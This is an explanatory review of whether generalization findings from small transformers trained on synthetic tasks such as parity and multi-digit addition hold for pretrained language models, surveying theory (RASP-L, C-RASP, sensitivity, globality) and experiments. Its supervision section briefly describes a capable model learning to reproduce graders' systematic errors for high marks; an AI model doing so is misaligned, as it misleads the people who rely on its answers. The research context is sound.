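# Do generalization results from small networks trained on synthetic tasks hold for pretrained language models?

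## The question and the two bodies of evidence

Generalization is how well a machine learning model does on examples that were not in its training data. One form of it is doing well on hard problems after training on easy ones. Two bodies of experiments test this, and they seem to disagree. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a small network trained on additions of up to seven digits could not add eight-digit numbers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) put a few easy science questions and their answers into a large language model's prompt. The model then did almost as well on hard questions as it did when the questions in the prompt were hard.

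Both findings have exceptions, but the broad contrast still needs explaining. The transformers in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) trained on sums of up to 40 digits and could then add 100-digit numbers, though their success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training data. As an exception to the other finding, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that easy training data helps less as the gap in difficulty widens.

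The two results may not conflict, because the experiments differ in nearly everything. The small network was trained only on addition, and the language model on a vast body of text. "Harder" meant one more digit for the small network and, for example, a higher school grade for the language model. The addition experiment counts correct sums, whereas Hase and colleagues measure how much of the benefit of training on hard data a model also gets from training on easy data. A model can do well on that measure and still get many hard questions wrong. Hase and colleagues say their results are consistent with earlier work in which networks failed on problems with more reasoning steps.

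The question is how far results from small networks apply to large pretrained ones. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, give two reasons for doubt. First, large language models have many more layers and far more parameters than the networks researchers usually use to test the theory, so a theoretical limit might never affect them at realistic input lengths. Second, training on billions of tokens of varied text may give a model abilities that never appear in a network trained only on the target task.

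### Why supervision depends on the answer

Someone who trains a model has to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easy for third-grade science but often not for specialist physics. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that PhD holders and PhD students can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specific problems wrong, even when an objective answer exists.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* explains that labels at the edge of human knowledge are noisy, because experts disagree, and expensive, because they take expert time. Systematic errors are the worst case, because a capable model can learn to reproduce them. Anthropic compares this to a student who learns to write answers he knows are flawed because his less intelligent teacher gives them high grades. One way around the problem is to train the model only on easy tasks, which people can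 label with confidence, and rely on it to extend what it learns to hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

Training a system on easy tasks so that it can do hard ones is useful only to someone who knows when it works, and nobody can check this directly if nobody can grade the hard answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this point about using AI systems to do safety research. For example, researchers might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it becomes good at designing a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The predictions are easy to score, but the experiment design is not. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues see two ways to justify the hope. People could get better at evaluating the hard task, or they could come to understand generalization well enough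 to predict it.

Small networks look like a good place to build that understanding. They take little compute to train, their tasks have known answers at every level of difficulty, and there are mathematical results about what they can and cannot do. Experiments on them might also fill a gap in benchmark studies of large models. Those studies need trustworthy labels to measure success, so they can't cover the hard questions that nobody can label, a limit Hase and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. But a theory that fits small networks and misdescribes large ones would be worse than no theory, since it could lead people to approve a training plan that fails or reject one that would have worked.

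### The models and how they train

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model might treat "addition" as a single token and split "4827" into "48" and "27". Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", after which most of the probability should fall on "Berlin".

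The network that does this is usually a transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. At every position in the sequence it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there and what the network has computed about it. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and then a small network transforms each position's vector separately. To complete "Maria has a dog and Tom has a cat. Maria's pet is a", the model has to move information about "dog" to the last position.

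Attention is a weighted average. For position i, and in a model that works from left to right, it computes

output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), summed over all positions j ≤ i,

where v(j) is the information available from position j, and the weights a(i, j) are positive and add up to 1. The model computes the weights from the contents of the two positions, so that a good match gets a large weight. In the sentence about pets, a trained model can put most of the weight at the last position on "dog" and very little on "cat".

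The average itself does not depend on order, so swapping two earlier vectors leaves it unchanged, even though 37 and 73 are different numbers. A transformer gets information about each token's position from positional encoding. In one common version, the model learns a separate vector for each position, up to some maximum, and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. This suggests one way long inputs can cause trouble. If every training sequence has 20 tokens and starts at position 1, training never adjusts the vector for position 21.

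A from-scratch model is a network, usually small, whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) start at random values and which trains only on the task under study. That task is typically synthetic, meaning that a program generates its instances by a known rule. A common example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For 0110100 the answer is yes, because it contains three. The program can generate strings of 8 digits or 800 and compute the correct answer for each. A model that trains on short strings and gives correct answers on longer ones shows length generalization.

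A pretrained model first learns a much broader task, predicting the next token across a large and varied body of text, and its developers then adapt it to particular uses. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a field-wide shift away from specialised systems that each learned one task from labelled data. One way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which continues the training on examples of the task, such as 160 labelled science questions, and changes the weights. Another is in-context learning, which puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. For example, after "cat → tac, dog → god, sun →", a model may continue with "nus".

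Terms in this area are used loosely, and Hase and colleagues use "finetuning" for both, but it helps to distinguish them. A model that answers college physics questions after seeing ten easy examples in its prompt probably had most of the knowledge already, because ten examples can't teach much physics. Hase and colleagues also interpret their result this way, with the easy examples drawing out what the model learned in pretraining. A network trained from scratch has no earlier knowledge to draw on, so if it fails at eight-digit addition, it fails at something it had to learn entirely from shorter sums.

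Researchers can also fine-tune a pretrained model on a synthetic task such as parity or copying, so that training starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Training the same network on the same examples from each starting point comes closest to isolating what pretraining contributes. There is reason to expect a difference, because in *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), fine-tuning a model from later checkpoints of its natural-language pretraining gave better results on synthetic problems longer than those in the training set.

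Written-out reasoning complicates comparisons of either kind. A model that answers at once must compute the answer in a fixed number of layers. With a chain of thought, it writes intermediate steps first, and each step becomes input for the next. For 47 + 38 it might write "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8; answer 85". These steps add computation, and in theory enough of them let a transformer carry out any computation. Much of the theory of what transformers cannot do covers only models that answer without intermediate steps, so a language model that solves a supposedly impossible problem by writing out its work does not contradict that theory.

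### How the experiments keep score

An in-distribution test uses new examples of the same kind as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples of a different kind, and in this field the difference is usually length or difficulty. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on sequences of at most 100 tokens, then tested it in distribution on new sequences within that range and out of distribution on sequences of 101 to 200 tokens. Researchers know exactly where the boundary lies for a model trained from scratch, because they generated every training example, but they have to guess for a pretrained model. A 150-token sequence is longer than anything in the fine-tuning set, but the model may have processed thousands of similar sequences during pretraining.

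Most of these experiments score by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if all of it is right. If the correct sum is 1000 and the model writes 1001, it gets no credit for the three correct digits. This rule is sensible for arithmetic, but it exaggerates the effect of length. A model that gets each digit right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, gets a 10-digit answer entirely right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90) but a 100-digit answer only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). When accuracy falls steeply with length, the exact-match score alone therefore can't show whether the network never learned the procedure or learned it and makes occasional slips.

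Much of the easy-to-hard evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where guessing raises scores. A model that guesses among four options gets 25% on average, so 40% is a weak result, whereas a model could not get 40% of 100-digit sums right by guessing. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) corrects for guessing by rescaling accuracy as (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the raw accuracy and b is the accuracy of guessing. With four options, a raw accuracy of 40% becomes 20%.

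### Four ways in which a finding can carry over

People who ask whether small-model results "hold" for language models can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The question may be about *which tasks the model fails*. For example, if small transformers cannot compute parity on strings longer than those they were trained on, do pretrained models also fail on long strings? Most of the theory addresses this sense of the question. Altabaa and colleagues gave many of the same tasks to small networks and to language models, and found that each failed some tasks on which the other succeeded.

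They may care only *whether an intervention helps*. Someone who finds that a change to the architecture, data format or positional encoding improves a small network may want to know whether it is worth trying on a large one. The small network can be a good guide here even if it fails in very different ways from the large one. For instance, in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) took a component that had helped networks of under 100 million parameters on synthetic tasks and found that it also helped language models of up to 8 billion.

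Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, ask *which internal mechanism a model uses*. A well-known candidate is the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. In the sequence "m 2 p 5 m", one attention head records at every position which token came just before it, so the position of "2" carries the information "preceded by m". At the final "m", a head in a later layer searches for a position with that record, finds "2", and copies it as the prediction. A small network may learn this circuit for a retrieval task, but showing that a pretrained model solves the same task in the same way requires separate evidence, such as a drop in accuracy when the heads are disabled.

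The most demanding sense is *how accurate the model is at a given problem size*. A small-network result would have to predict a number, such as the share of 30-digit sums that a language model gets right. A result can rank tasks correctly by difficulty and still be far off on every figure. The figure matters a good deal for supervision, because a developer who plans to train only on easy problems needs to know how often the model will be wrong on the hard ones.

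In an invented example, some of these carry over to a pretrained model and others do not. A researcher trains small transformers from scratch to reverse strings of up to 20 letters, and at 40 letters they get 2% right. Numbering the letters, so that "abc" becomes "1a 2b 3c", raises this to 90%. She then gives a pretrained model a few short examples in its prompt. It reverses 70% of the 40-letter strings correctly without the numbers and 95% with them, and its accuracy hardly changes when she disables the attention heads that resemble those the small networks relied on. The remedy carried over, but the mechanism did not, the small networks' accuracy was a poor predictor of the pretrained model's, and the predicted breakdown at 40 letters did not occur. If she had tested only 400-letter strings, almost all of which the pretrained model also gets wrong, she would have reported that the small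 networks correctly predicted the failure.

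## What theory predicts about which tasks extrapolate

Small transformers extrapolate well on some tasks and not at all on others. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained to sort lists of up to 35 numbers did well on lists of 50. Networks they trained on parity did no better than chance on strings only five digits longer than the training examples.

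Parity is expressible by transformers (some setting of the weights computes it) but not learnable in practice (training does not find that setting). Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, recount that Chiang and Cholak constructed such weights by hand but could not get training to find such a solution. A theory of length generalization therefore has to predict which solution training will reach, out of all those that fit the short examples.

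### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues propose that transformers easily learn tasks that are easy to write as programs for a transformer. They start from RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do. A RASP program can apply a function to each token separately, or it can select earlier positions by some rule and combine their values, as attention does. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step as many times as the input requires.

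RASP-L (the L stands for "learnable") leaves out operations that a transformer could perform in principle but would struggle to learn. Its programs use only small integers. They can check which of two positions comes first, or step to the next or previous position, but they cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving one to find the middle of the input. Positional vectors that support halving on 20-token inputs might not support it on 50-token inputs.

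The conjecture is that a transformer is likely to length-generalize on a task if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program exists for it, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the training examples but fails on longer ones. In a counting task, for example, a model given 2 and 5 has to write 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program can do this by reading the two endpoints, then adding one to the latest number until it reaches the end. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly through 100. But when every training sequence had the same length, the models did not generalize at all, presumably because some shortcut fitted the data equally well.

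The idea behind the conjecture is that a transformer tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training data, which sometimes leads to surprising predictions. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to say whether all 20 bits of a string were 1s, using training data in which any 0 was among the first 15 bits. The network could have fit this data without checking the last five bits, but it scored 100% on strings with a 0 among them. This is consistent with the idea because searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line of RASP-L, and ignoring the last five bits would have made the program longer.

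The conjecture did well across seven tasks. The models generalized on the four with short programs: counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying strings without repeated symbols. They failed on addition, parity and copying with repeats, for which Zhou and colleagues had no short program. But failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict how far a model will extrapolate, and that finding the shortest program for a given training set is probably intractable.

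### Majority and parity as programs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) base their proofs in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* on C-RASP, a precisely defined programming language based on counting. At each position i, a C-RASP program can count how many positions up to i meet some condition. It can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no results with "and" and "not". The result at the last position is the program's answer. An extended version can also use a token's place in a repeating cycle, such as whether its position is even, and look back a fixed number of tokens.

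Majority, the task of deciding whether a string has at least as many 1s as 0s, takes three lines:

C₁(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 1

C₀(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 0

M(i) = yes if C₁(i) ≥ C₀(i), otherwise no

On the string 01101 the program runs as follows, with the parity of the 1s added for comparison.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
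| Digit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C₀ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd number of 1s | no | yes | no | no | yes |

A transformer can run this program easily. An attention head that attends equally to every position computes the fraction of 1s, here 3/5, and another computes the fraction of 0s, 2/5. The small network in the same layer then compares the two fractions. The transformer's weights don't depend on the length of the string, so weights that work for 5 digits also work for 500.

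Parity starts with the same count, C₁, but then needs its remainder after division by 2, and C-RASP has no such operation. For strings of up to five digits, a program could instead check whether C₁ equals 1, 3 or 5, but longer strings need more checks, so no fixed list covers every length. The extended language can tell whether a position is even, which is enough to recognize a string of a's of even length, but the position of the last digit doesn't determine whether the number of 1s is even. Huang and colleagues prove that no program in the extended language computes parity.

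### What the theorem guarantees

Their main theorem concerns an idealized form of training. For each length n, this training considers all transformers that can read up to n tokens and that give the right output on every input of length n/2 or less. It selects one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible among them. The complexity score adds up the numbers of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, several measures of the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends only on token positions. Repeating this for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a sequence of transformers, and the theorem addresses whether each also gives the right output on inputs longer than n/2, up to its maximum length n.

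These transformers are all different networks, and the later ones have more positional vectors. To compare them, Huang and colleagues define a limit transformer, a mathematical object that nobody trains or runs. It accepts inputs of any length and represents the algorithm that these transformers might share. The theorem requires a limit transformer that uses position in only two ways. First, its positional vectors repeat in a fixed cycle. Second, any further effect of position on attention depends only on the distance between two tokens and disappears beyond some fixed distance.

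If a limit transformer of this kind computes the task, then beyond some length every transformer that the procedure selects is correct on all inputs it can read. The complexity of the selected transformers stays below a fixed bound, so they can implement only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, and once the training lengths include that input, the procedure never selects that algorithm again. After finitely many such eliminations, only correct algorithms remain. Every C-RASP program translates into a limit transformer of the required kind, so the guarantee covers the majority task.

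Huang and colleagues do not prove the converse of the theorem, that a task without a C-RASP program must fail. They show that when no suitable limit transformer exists, the procedure fails for some choice of training lengths, but the failure may appear only on tests much longer than twice the training length. Limit transformers might also be able to compute some tasks that C-RASP cannot.

They can close that second gap for copying and addition. Suppose Alice holds the first half of an input and Bob the second. For a limit transformer of the required kind, the number of bits Alice must send Bob so that he can finish the computation grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Copying an arbitrary string requires far more bits, since Bob has to know every symbol. Addition does too, because adding zero to a number amounts to copying it. But the argument doesn't rule out parity, because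 Alice could send one bit to indicate whether her half contains an odd number of 1s.

So the prediction of failure rests mostly on experiments, which support it well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The networks generalized on the 13 of 17 simple formal languages that have programs in the extended version of C-RASP, and failed on the other four. However, the researchers chose training settings by the networks' performance on lengths up to 100, so someone with only short examples might have less success even on tasks that have such programs.

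### Sensitivity and sharp solutions

Hahn and Rofin explain the trouble with parity without mentioning programs. They ask how often changing one input bit changes the answer. For a yes-or-no function f and a string x of n bits, let s(x, f) be the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. The average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of that length:

asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ s(x, f), summed over all 2ⁿ strings x.

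Flipping any bit changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so parity has s(x, f) = n for every string x and an average sensitivity of n.

Majority is much less sensitive than parity. With three bits, the strings 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, because no single flip changes which digit is more common. The other six strings, such as 110, have sensitivity 2, because flipping either of the two matching digits changes the answer. The average is therefore (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. For any odd n, flipping a bit changes the answer only when the other n − 1 bits split evenly. With 101 bits, the other 100 split evenly about 8% of the time, so the average sensitivity is about 101 × 0.08, or 8, compared with 101 for parity. The average sensitivity of majority grows like the square root of n.

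High sensitivity is hard for a transformer to achieve because attention takes averages. If a head attends equally to 101 bits, flipping one bit changes the average only slightly, but for parity that change must always reverse the answer. The network can amplify the change with large weights or with layer normalization, which rescales each vector by its spread and so can turn a small difference into a large one. However, this amplification also magnifies any small error in the weights.

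Hahn and Rofin make this precise with a measure of sharpness. Shift all the weights by a tiny random amount and record the squared change in the network's output, averaged over inputs and shifts. With the two answers coded as +1 and −1, they prove that on very long inputs the sharpness is at least

asₙ(f)/n, minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks.

For parity, the ratio is n/n = 1 at every length. The squared change would be 1 if the disturbed network output 0, halfway between its two answers, on every string. For majority, the ratio is 0.5 at three bits and about 0.08 at 101 bits, and it approaches zero as length increases, so the theorem implies no obstacle for majority.

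A transformer that solves parity on long strings needs very precise weights, and small changes to them greatly increase the error. A random starting point is unlikely to be near such weights, since highly sensitive transformers occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights. Gradient descent (the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error) also tends to settle where small changes to the weights affect the error less. Even a network that gets close enough to be right on short strings will go wrong on long ones, because the weights must be more precise as the strings grow.

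Their experiments are consistent with the theorem. In transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and hardly at all for majority. While networks were learning 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero. However, the theorem describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. It also applies to encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole string, whereas in most language models each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Finally, it covers only answers given in a single pass; *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that writing out intermediate steps greatly reduces the sharpness.

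Low sensitivity does not guarantee success either. Huang and colleagues' networks failed on a language with the letters a, b and e, where the task is to decide whether the last letter other than e is a b. Average sensitivity is low because usually only the final few letters of a random string matter. But no C-RASP program exists for the task, so C-RASP predicts this failure better than sensitivity does.

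### The globality barrier

Some tasks are hard to learn even at the training length. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) attribute this to how many input tokens a network must combine to get any information about the answer. They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs in the whole input, give usable information about the answer. Information is usable if the mutual information shrinks no faster than polynomially as the input gets longer.

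In their main example, 2n points form either two separate rings of n points or one ring of 2n. The input lists the connections between points in no helpful order, and the network has to say whether two given points are in the same ring. Any n − 1 of the connections look statistically the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A network that has learned to combine only a few connections still does no better than guessing, so training can't build up the solution gradually. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task at n = 7 within 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new examples. The amount of training that models with 25 million and 85 million parameters needed also increased rapidly as n grew.

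Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer with random initial weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They prove the "only if" half for a variant with either one ring or three, under technical assumptions about the network and its training. Larger networks also fail on this variant if their size and training time grow only polynomially with input size.

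Globality and sensitivity can differ on the same task. Ordinary parity is highly sensitive, but its globality is low because knowing how often each token occurs is enough to find the number of 1s. The parity of a hidden subset of the bits does not have low globality for this reason, since the overall counts no longer determine the answer. The two measures may differ because globality concerns whether training can get started at a given length, while sensitivity concerns whether a solution still works at longer lengths.

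A network that learns a low-globality task has not necessarily learned the intended procedure. On random graphs with 24 points and 24 connections, a transformer exceeded 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. Abbe and colleagues present evidence that it relied on shortcuts, such as counting how many connections a point has. Counting connections doesn't help on the rings, where every point has the same number.

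### How long the training examples must be

The theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees length generalization once training inputs exceed some length, but doesn't specify that length, which could be 50 tokens or 50 billion. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first estimates, for transformers with one or two layers, in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They prove that a transformer generalizes once its internal behavior on long inputs can be simulated by its behavior on inputs as short as those in training.

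No such estimate can exist for C-RASP in general. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that once programs have two layers of counting, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program. The proof translates polynomial equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs, so that a program accepts some string exactly when its equation has a solution. If the training length were computable, one could decide whether any such equation has a solution by checking its program on all strings up to that length, but mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this. This is a worst-case result, and simple tasks can have much lower bounds. For majority, learned with one-layer programs, Yang and colleagues cite a bound that grows only with the square of the largest constant in the program.

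A bound does exist for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, including inside attention, although the length it requires can be exponential in the size of the program. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, extend this approach to cover the number of training examples as well as their length. Suppose a network trains on N random strings of up to K symbols, from an alphabet of s symbols. With high probability, its error rate on strings of any greater maximum length is at most

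B / (N · a), where a = P(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C).

Here B depends on the sizes of the networks and the required confidence, and C is a length by which any difference between the learned network and the correct one must show up. Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. The binomial appears because a string may have to trigger up to C changes of state before a difference shows up, and each random symbol triggers the next change with probability at least 1/s.

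With a two-symbol alphabet and C = 10, a is 1/1,024 for strings of up to 10 symbols and about 0.59 for strings of up to 20, so doubling the length improves the bound as much as collecting 600 times as many strings. Beyond 20 symbols, extra length adds little. If the maximum length is below 10, the bound guarantees nothing, however many strings there are. Henry and colleagues' experiments also show that, for the same total number of tokens, fewer, longer strings can work much better than more, shorter ones.

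The computable bound applies only to a weaker kind of transformer, with fixed precision and no positional encodings. These models can recognize only what certain finite automata can, which excludes majority, because no finite automaton can compare two counts that grow without limit. The bound also assumes random strings and an idealized learner, so it is better evidence that long examples help than of how many a real model needs.

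### The assumptions that pretraining breaks

Researchers have since tested predictions about retrieval and copying on pretrained models. The theories might not hold for these models because pretraining changes each of their assumptions. Most of the theories describe a network that starts with random weights, learns one task from examples of known length, and settles on the simplest solution that fits those examples. They also assume particular ways of encoding position.

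The globality result depends on random initialization, because a randomly initialized network does not favor the right combination of tokens over any other. A pretrained model may already have parts of the procedure, such as attention heads that follow a chain of links. That would make highly global tasks more learnable than Abbe and colleagues' theory predicts. Pretraining should help less with parity. It might place a model closer to a solution, but Hahn and Rofin's bound on sharpness applies to the finished network however it was trained, so we should still expect it to fail on long enough strings.

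The theory considers networks trained on one task, while language models are pretrained on many. A program that is long when written from scratch can be short when it reuses existing parts, as code does when it calls a library. Pretraining could therefore make a difficult task effectively simple, so that a model succeeds where the theory predicts failure. It might also make tasks with very short C-RASP programs harder than predicted. For example, a network trained only on majority can count every digit it sees, but a language model has to ignore the digits in its instructions and in any earlier examples.

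The theory assumes that the training lengths are known, but pretraining text may already contain long instances of the task, and Henry and colleagues' bound suggests that even a few of them could help a great deal. Huang and colleagues also assume that the model has fitted every input up to the training length, but ordinary text never contains all of those inputs. For example, sums in which a carry passes through many digits are rare, so a shortcut that ignores long carries could survive pretraining, and the model would then do worse than the theorem guarantees.

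The theorem of Huang and colleagues assumes that training finds the simplest solution that fits the examples. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and may stop at the nearest solution that fits, which may not be the simplest, so a pretrained model could extrapolate better or worse than the theorem predicts. A model that already has a general method for copying could extend it to longer strings after very few examples, whereas one that has memorized the answers to short sums could use them to fit the fine-tuning data and then fail on longer sums. The theorem does not directly apply to in-context learning, which does not change the weights.

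Huang and colleagues' theorem covers only transformers that learn a separate vector for each position or have no positional encoding, and they leave other encodings to future work. Many language models instead use rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. This might make it easier to copy a string with repeated symbols, if the model can learn to look back by exactly the right distance, but a longer string requires a longer distance, which may not have come up in fine-tuning. Pretraining on long documents also makes positions beyond the fine-tuning lengths familiar. This should be of limited help, because Zhou and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both shifted their training examples to different positions, and their networks still failed on copying with repeats.

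## Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch

The theory predicts that transformers will not extrapolate on ordinary addition, and most networks trained from scratch do not. Researchers have greatly improved extrapolation by changing the format of the sums, which in effect makes the task easier.

### Addition and the order of the digits

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* trained a network with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits, and it learned to add 100-digit numbers. In the training data, the digits ran in reverse order and each had a marker beside it.

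Reversing the digits helps because of carrying. Take 258 + 346 = 604. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to start with the 6, but the hundreds digits add up to only 5. The model must also work out that 8 + 6 = 14 carries a 1 into the tens, and that 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 carries a 1 into the hundreds. With 341 in place of 346, the answer would be 599. The first digit of the answer can therefore depend on every digit of both numbers.

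With the digits reversed, the same problem is 852 + 643 = 406. The model adds 8 and 6 and writes 4, adds 5, 4 and the carry and writes 0, then adds 2, 3 and the carry and writes 6. Each step needs only two digits and a carry, and the model can recover the carry from the previous column (8 + 6 with a 4 below it means a carry of 1). A 100-digit sum repeats the same step more times.

The model still has to find the right two digits to add, and the markers, called index hints, help with that. With hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. To write the digit after "b", the network can search for the earlier b's, much as an induction head would, instead of counting positions. Each training example used a random run of consecutive markers from a list of 102, so training covered the markers needed for 100-digit sums. Without hints, networks with the same positional encoding did poorly even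 on new 40-digit sums. Networks trained on 10-digit sums without hints often summed digits next to the correct ones on 11-digit problems.

The reported accuracy of over 98% on 100-digit sums comes from the best of ten training runs. The ten networks were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All of them fitted the training data and solved new sums of up to 40 digits perfectly, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely, and two got almost no 100-digit sums right. Testing only on the shorter sums would therefore not have shown which networks could add longer numbers. Changing the order of the training data while keeping the starting weights also made a large difference.

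In the other eight networks, over 90% of the errors at 100 digits were single wrong digits. This suggests that these networks had mostly learned the procedure but made occasional mistakes, which greatly lower exact-match scores on long answers.

Training on longer sums helped more than proportionally. Networks that trained on up to 10 digits did not extrapolate at all, while those that trained on up to 20, 30 and 40 digits reached about 25, 45 and 100 digits. The networks trained on shorter sums had larger datasets, with 120 million examples for sums of up to 10 digits. Network size had no consistent effect. A network with 5 million parameters got 80% of 100-digit sums right after training on up to 40 digits, which was better than a network with 268 million.

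### What goes wrong in a three-digit sum

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) separates several faults that a single accuracy score can hide. It studies a one-layer transformer trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums include every pair of digits, with and without an incoming carry. They therefore cover every rule that column addition needs, so if the network fails on three-digit sums, missing rules cannot be the reason.

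A small transformer trained from scratch got 92% of two-digit sums right when they were written in the usual format, such as 49+07=056. Accuracy fell to 0.08% when Shintani added a leading zero to each number, as in 049+007=0056, which changes the positions of the digits but not the arithmetic. Several positional encodings designed for arithmetic did not fix this, but adding sums in the wider format to the training data raised accuracy on that format to 44%.

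Even with the wider format in its training data, the network got almost no real three-digit sums right. In the sums it had seen, the hundreds digit of the answer was always 0 or 1, depending on whether the tens column produced a carry. The network appeared to treat the hundreds digit as a signal for that carry rather than a digit to compute. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, extra examples aimed at this fault raised the share of answers with the top two digits correct from almost zero to 69%. The same amount of extra ordinary data had almost no effect.

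The lower digits were now usually wrong, and only 3% of those answers were entirely correct. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones helped most. When a larger, two-layer network with these repairs got the top two digits right, nearly all its remaining errors were in the tens place. A last set of examples for the tens digit raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those with a four-digit answer, from 66% to 82%.

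These repairs show which faults were present, but they aren't length generalization, since each one adds training data designed to fix a particular failure. The stages follow the order in which faults become visible as a researcher repairs them, and a different network might have different faults. Still, the experiment shows how little a test within the training range can reveal. Shintani found that a simple program could correctly answer every sum in a random held-out fifth of the two-digit data by looking up digit rules in the other four-fifths.

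### Why multiplication and remainders behave differently

Column addition uses the same rule in every column, so a network that locates digits by their relative distance could apply what it learned on short numbers to long ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) that this is why relative positional encodings help with addition. They predict failures only in the rare sums where a carry passes through a long run of columns that each add up to 9.

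Multiplication has no such fixed rule. The third digit from the right in a product depends on three pairs of digits, and the tenth can depend on ten pairs, plus the carries. Xu and colleagues therefore expect relative encodings to help much less.

Their analysis assumes unlimited training, and for addition with relative encodings they rely on other researchers' experiments. It also can't fully explain generalization, because the ten addition networks whose results varied so widely all used the same relative encoding. The encoding may make a general solution possible without ensuring that training finds it.

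Their own experiments mostly used absolute encodings, which give each position its own vector. Here the theory makes a precise prediction. A network that trains on numbers of up to n digits should ignore all digits beyond the nth, and so compute

(a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ),

where "mod" means the remainder after division. After training on four-digit numbers, it would answer 12,345 + 20,001 with 2,346, the sum of 2,345 and 1. This is plausible because the training data padded numbers with leading zeros, so the higher places never affected the answer.

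The prediction is easiest to test when the task is to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum. The remainder after division by 100 depends only on the last two digits, so a model that ignores the higher digits can still answer correctly, whereas the remainder after division by 101 depends on every digit. Xu and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on four-digit numbers and tested them on numbers of up to nine digits.

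| Divisor | Measured accuracy, 5 digits | Predicted accuracy, 6 to 9 digits | Measured accuracy, 6 to 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 0% | 1.0% | 0.9–1.2% |
| 150 | 33.2% | 33.3% | 32.3–33.7% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 100% | 93.5–98.9% |

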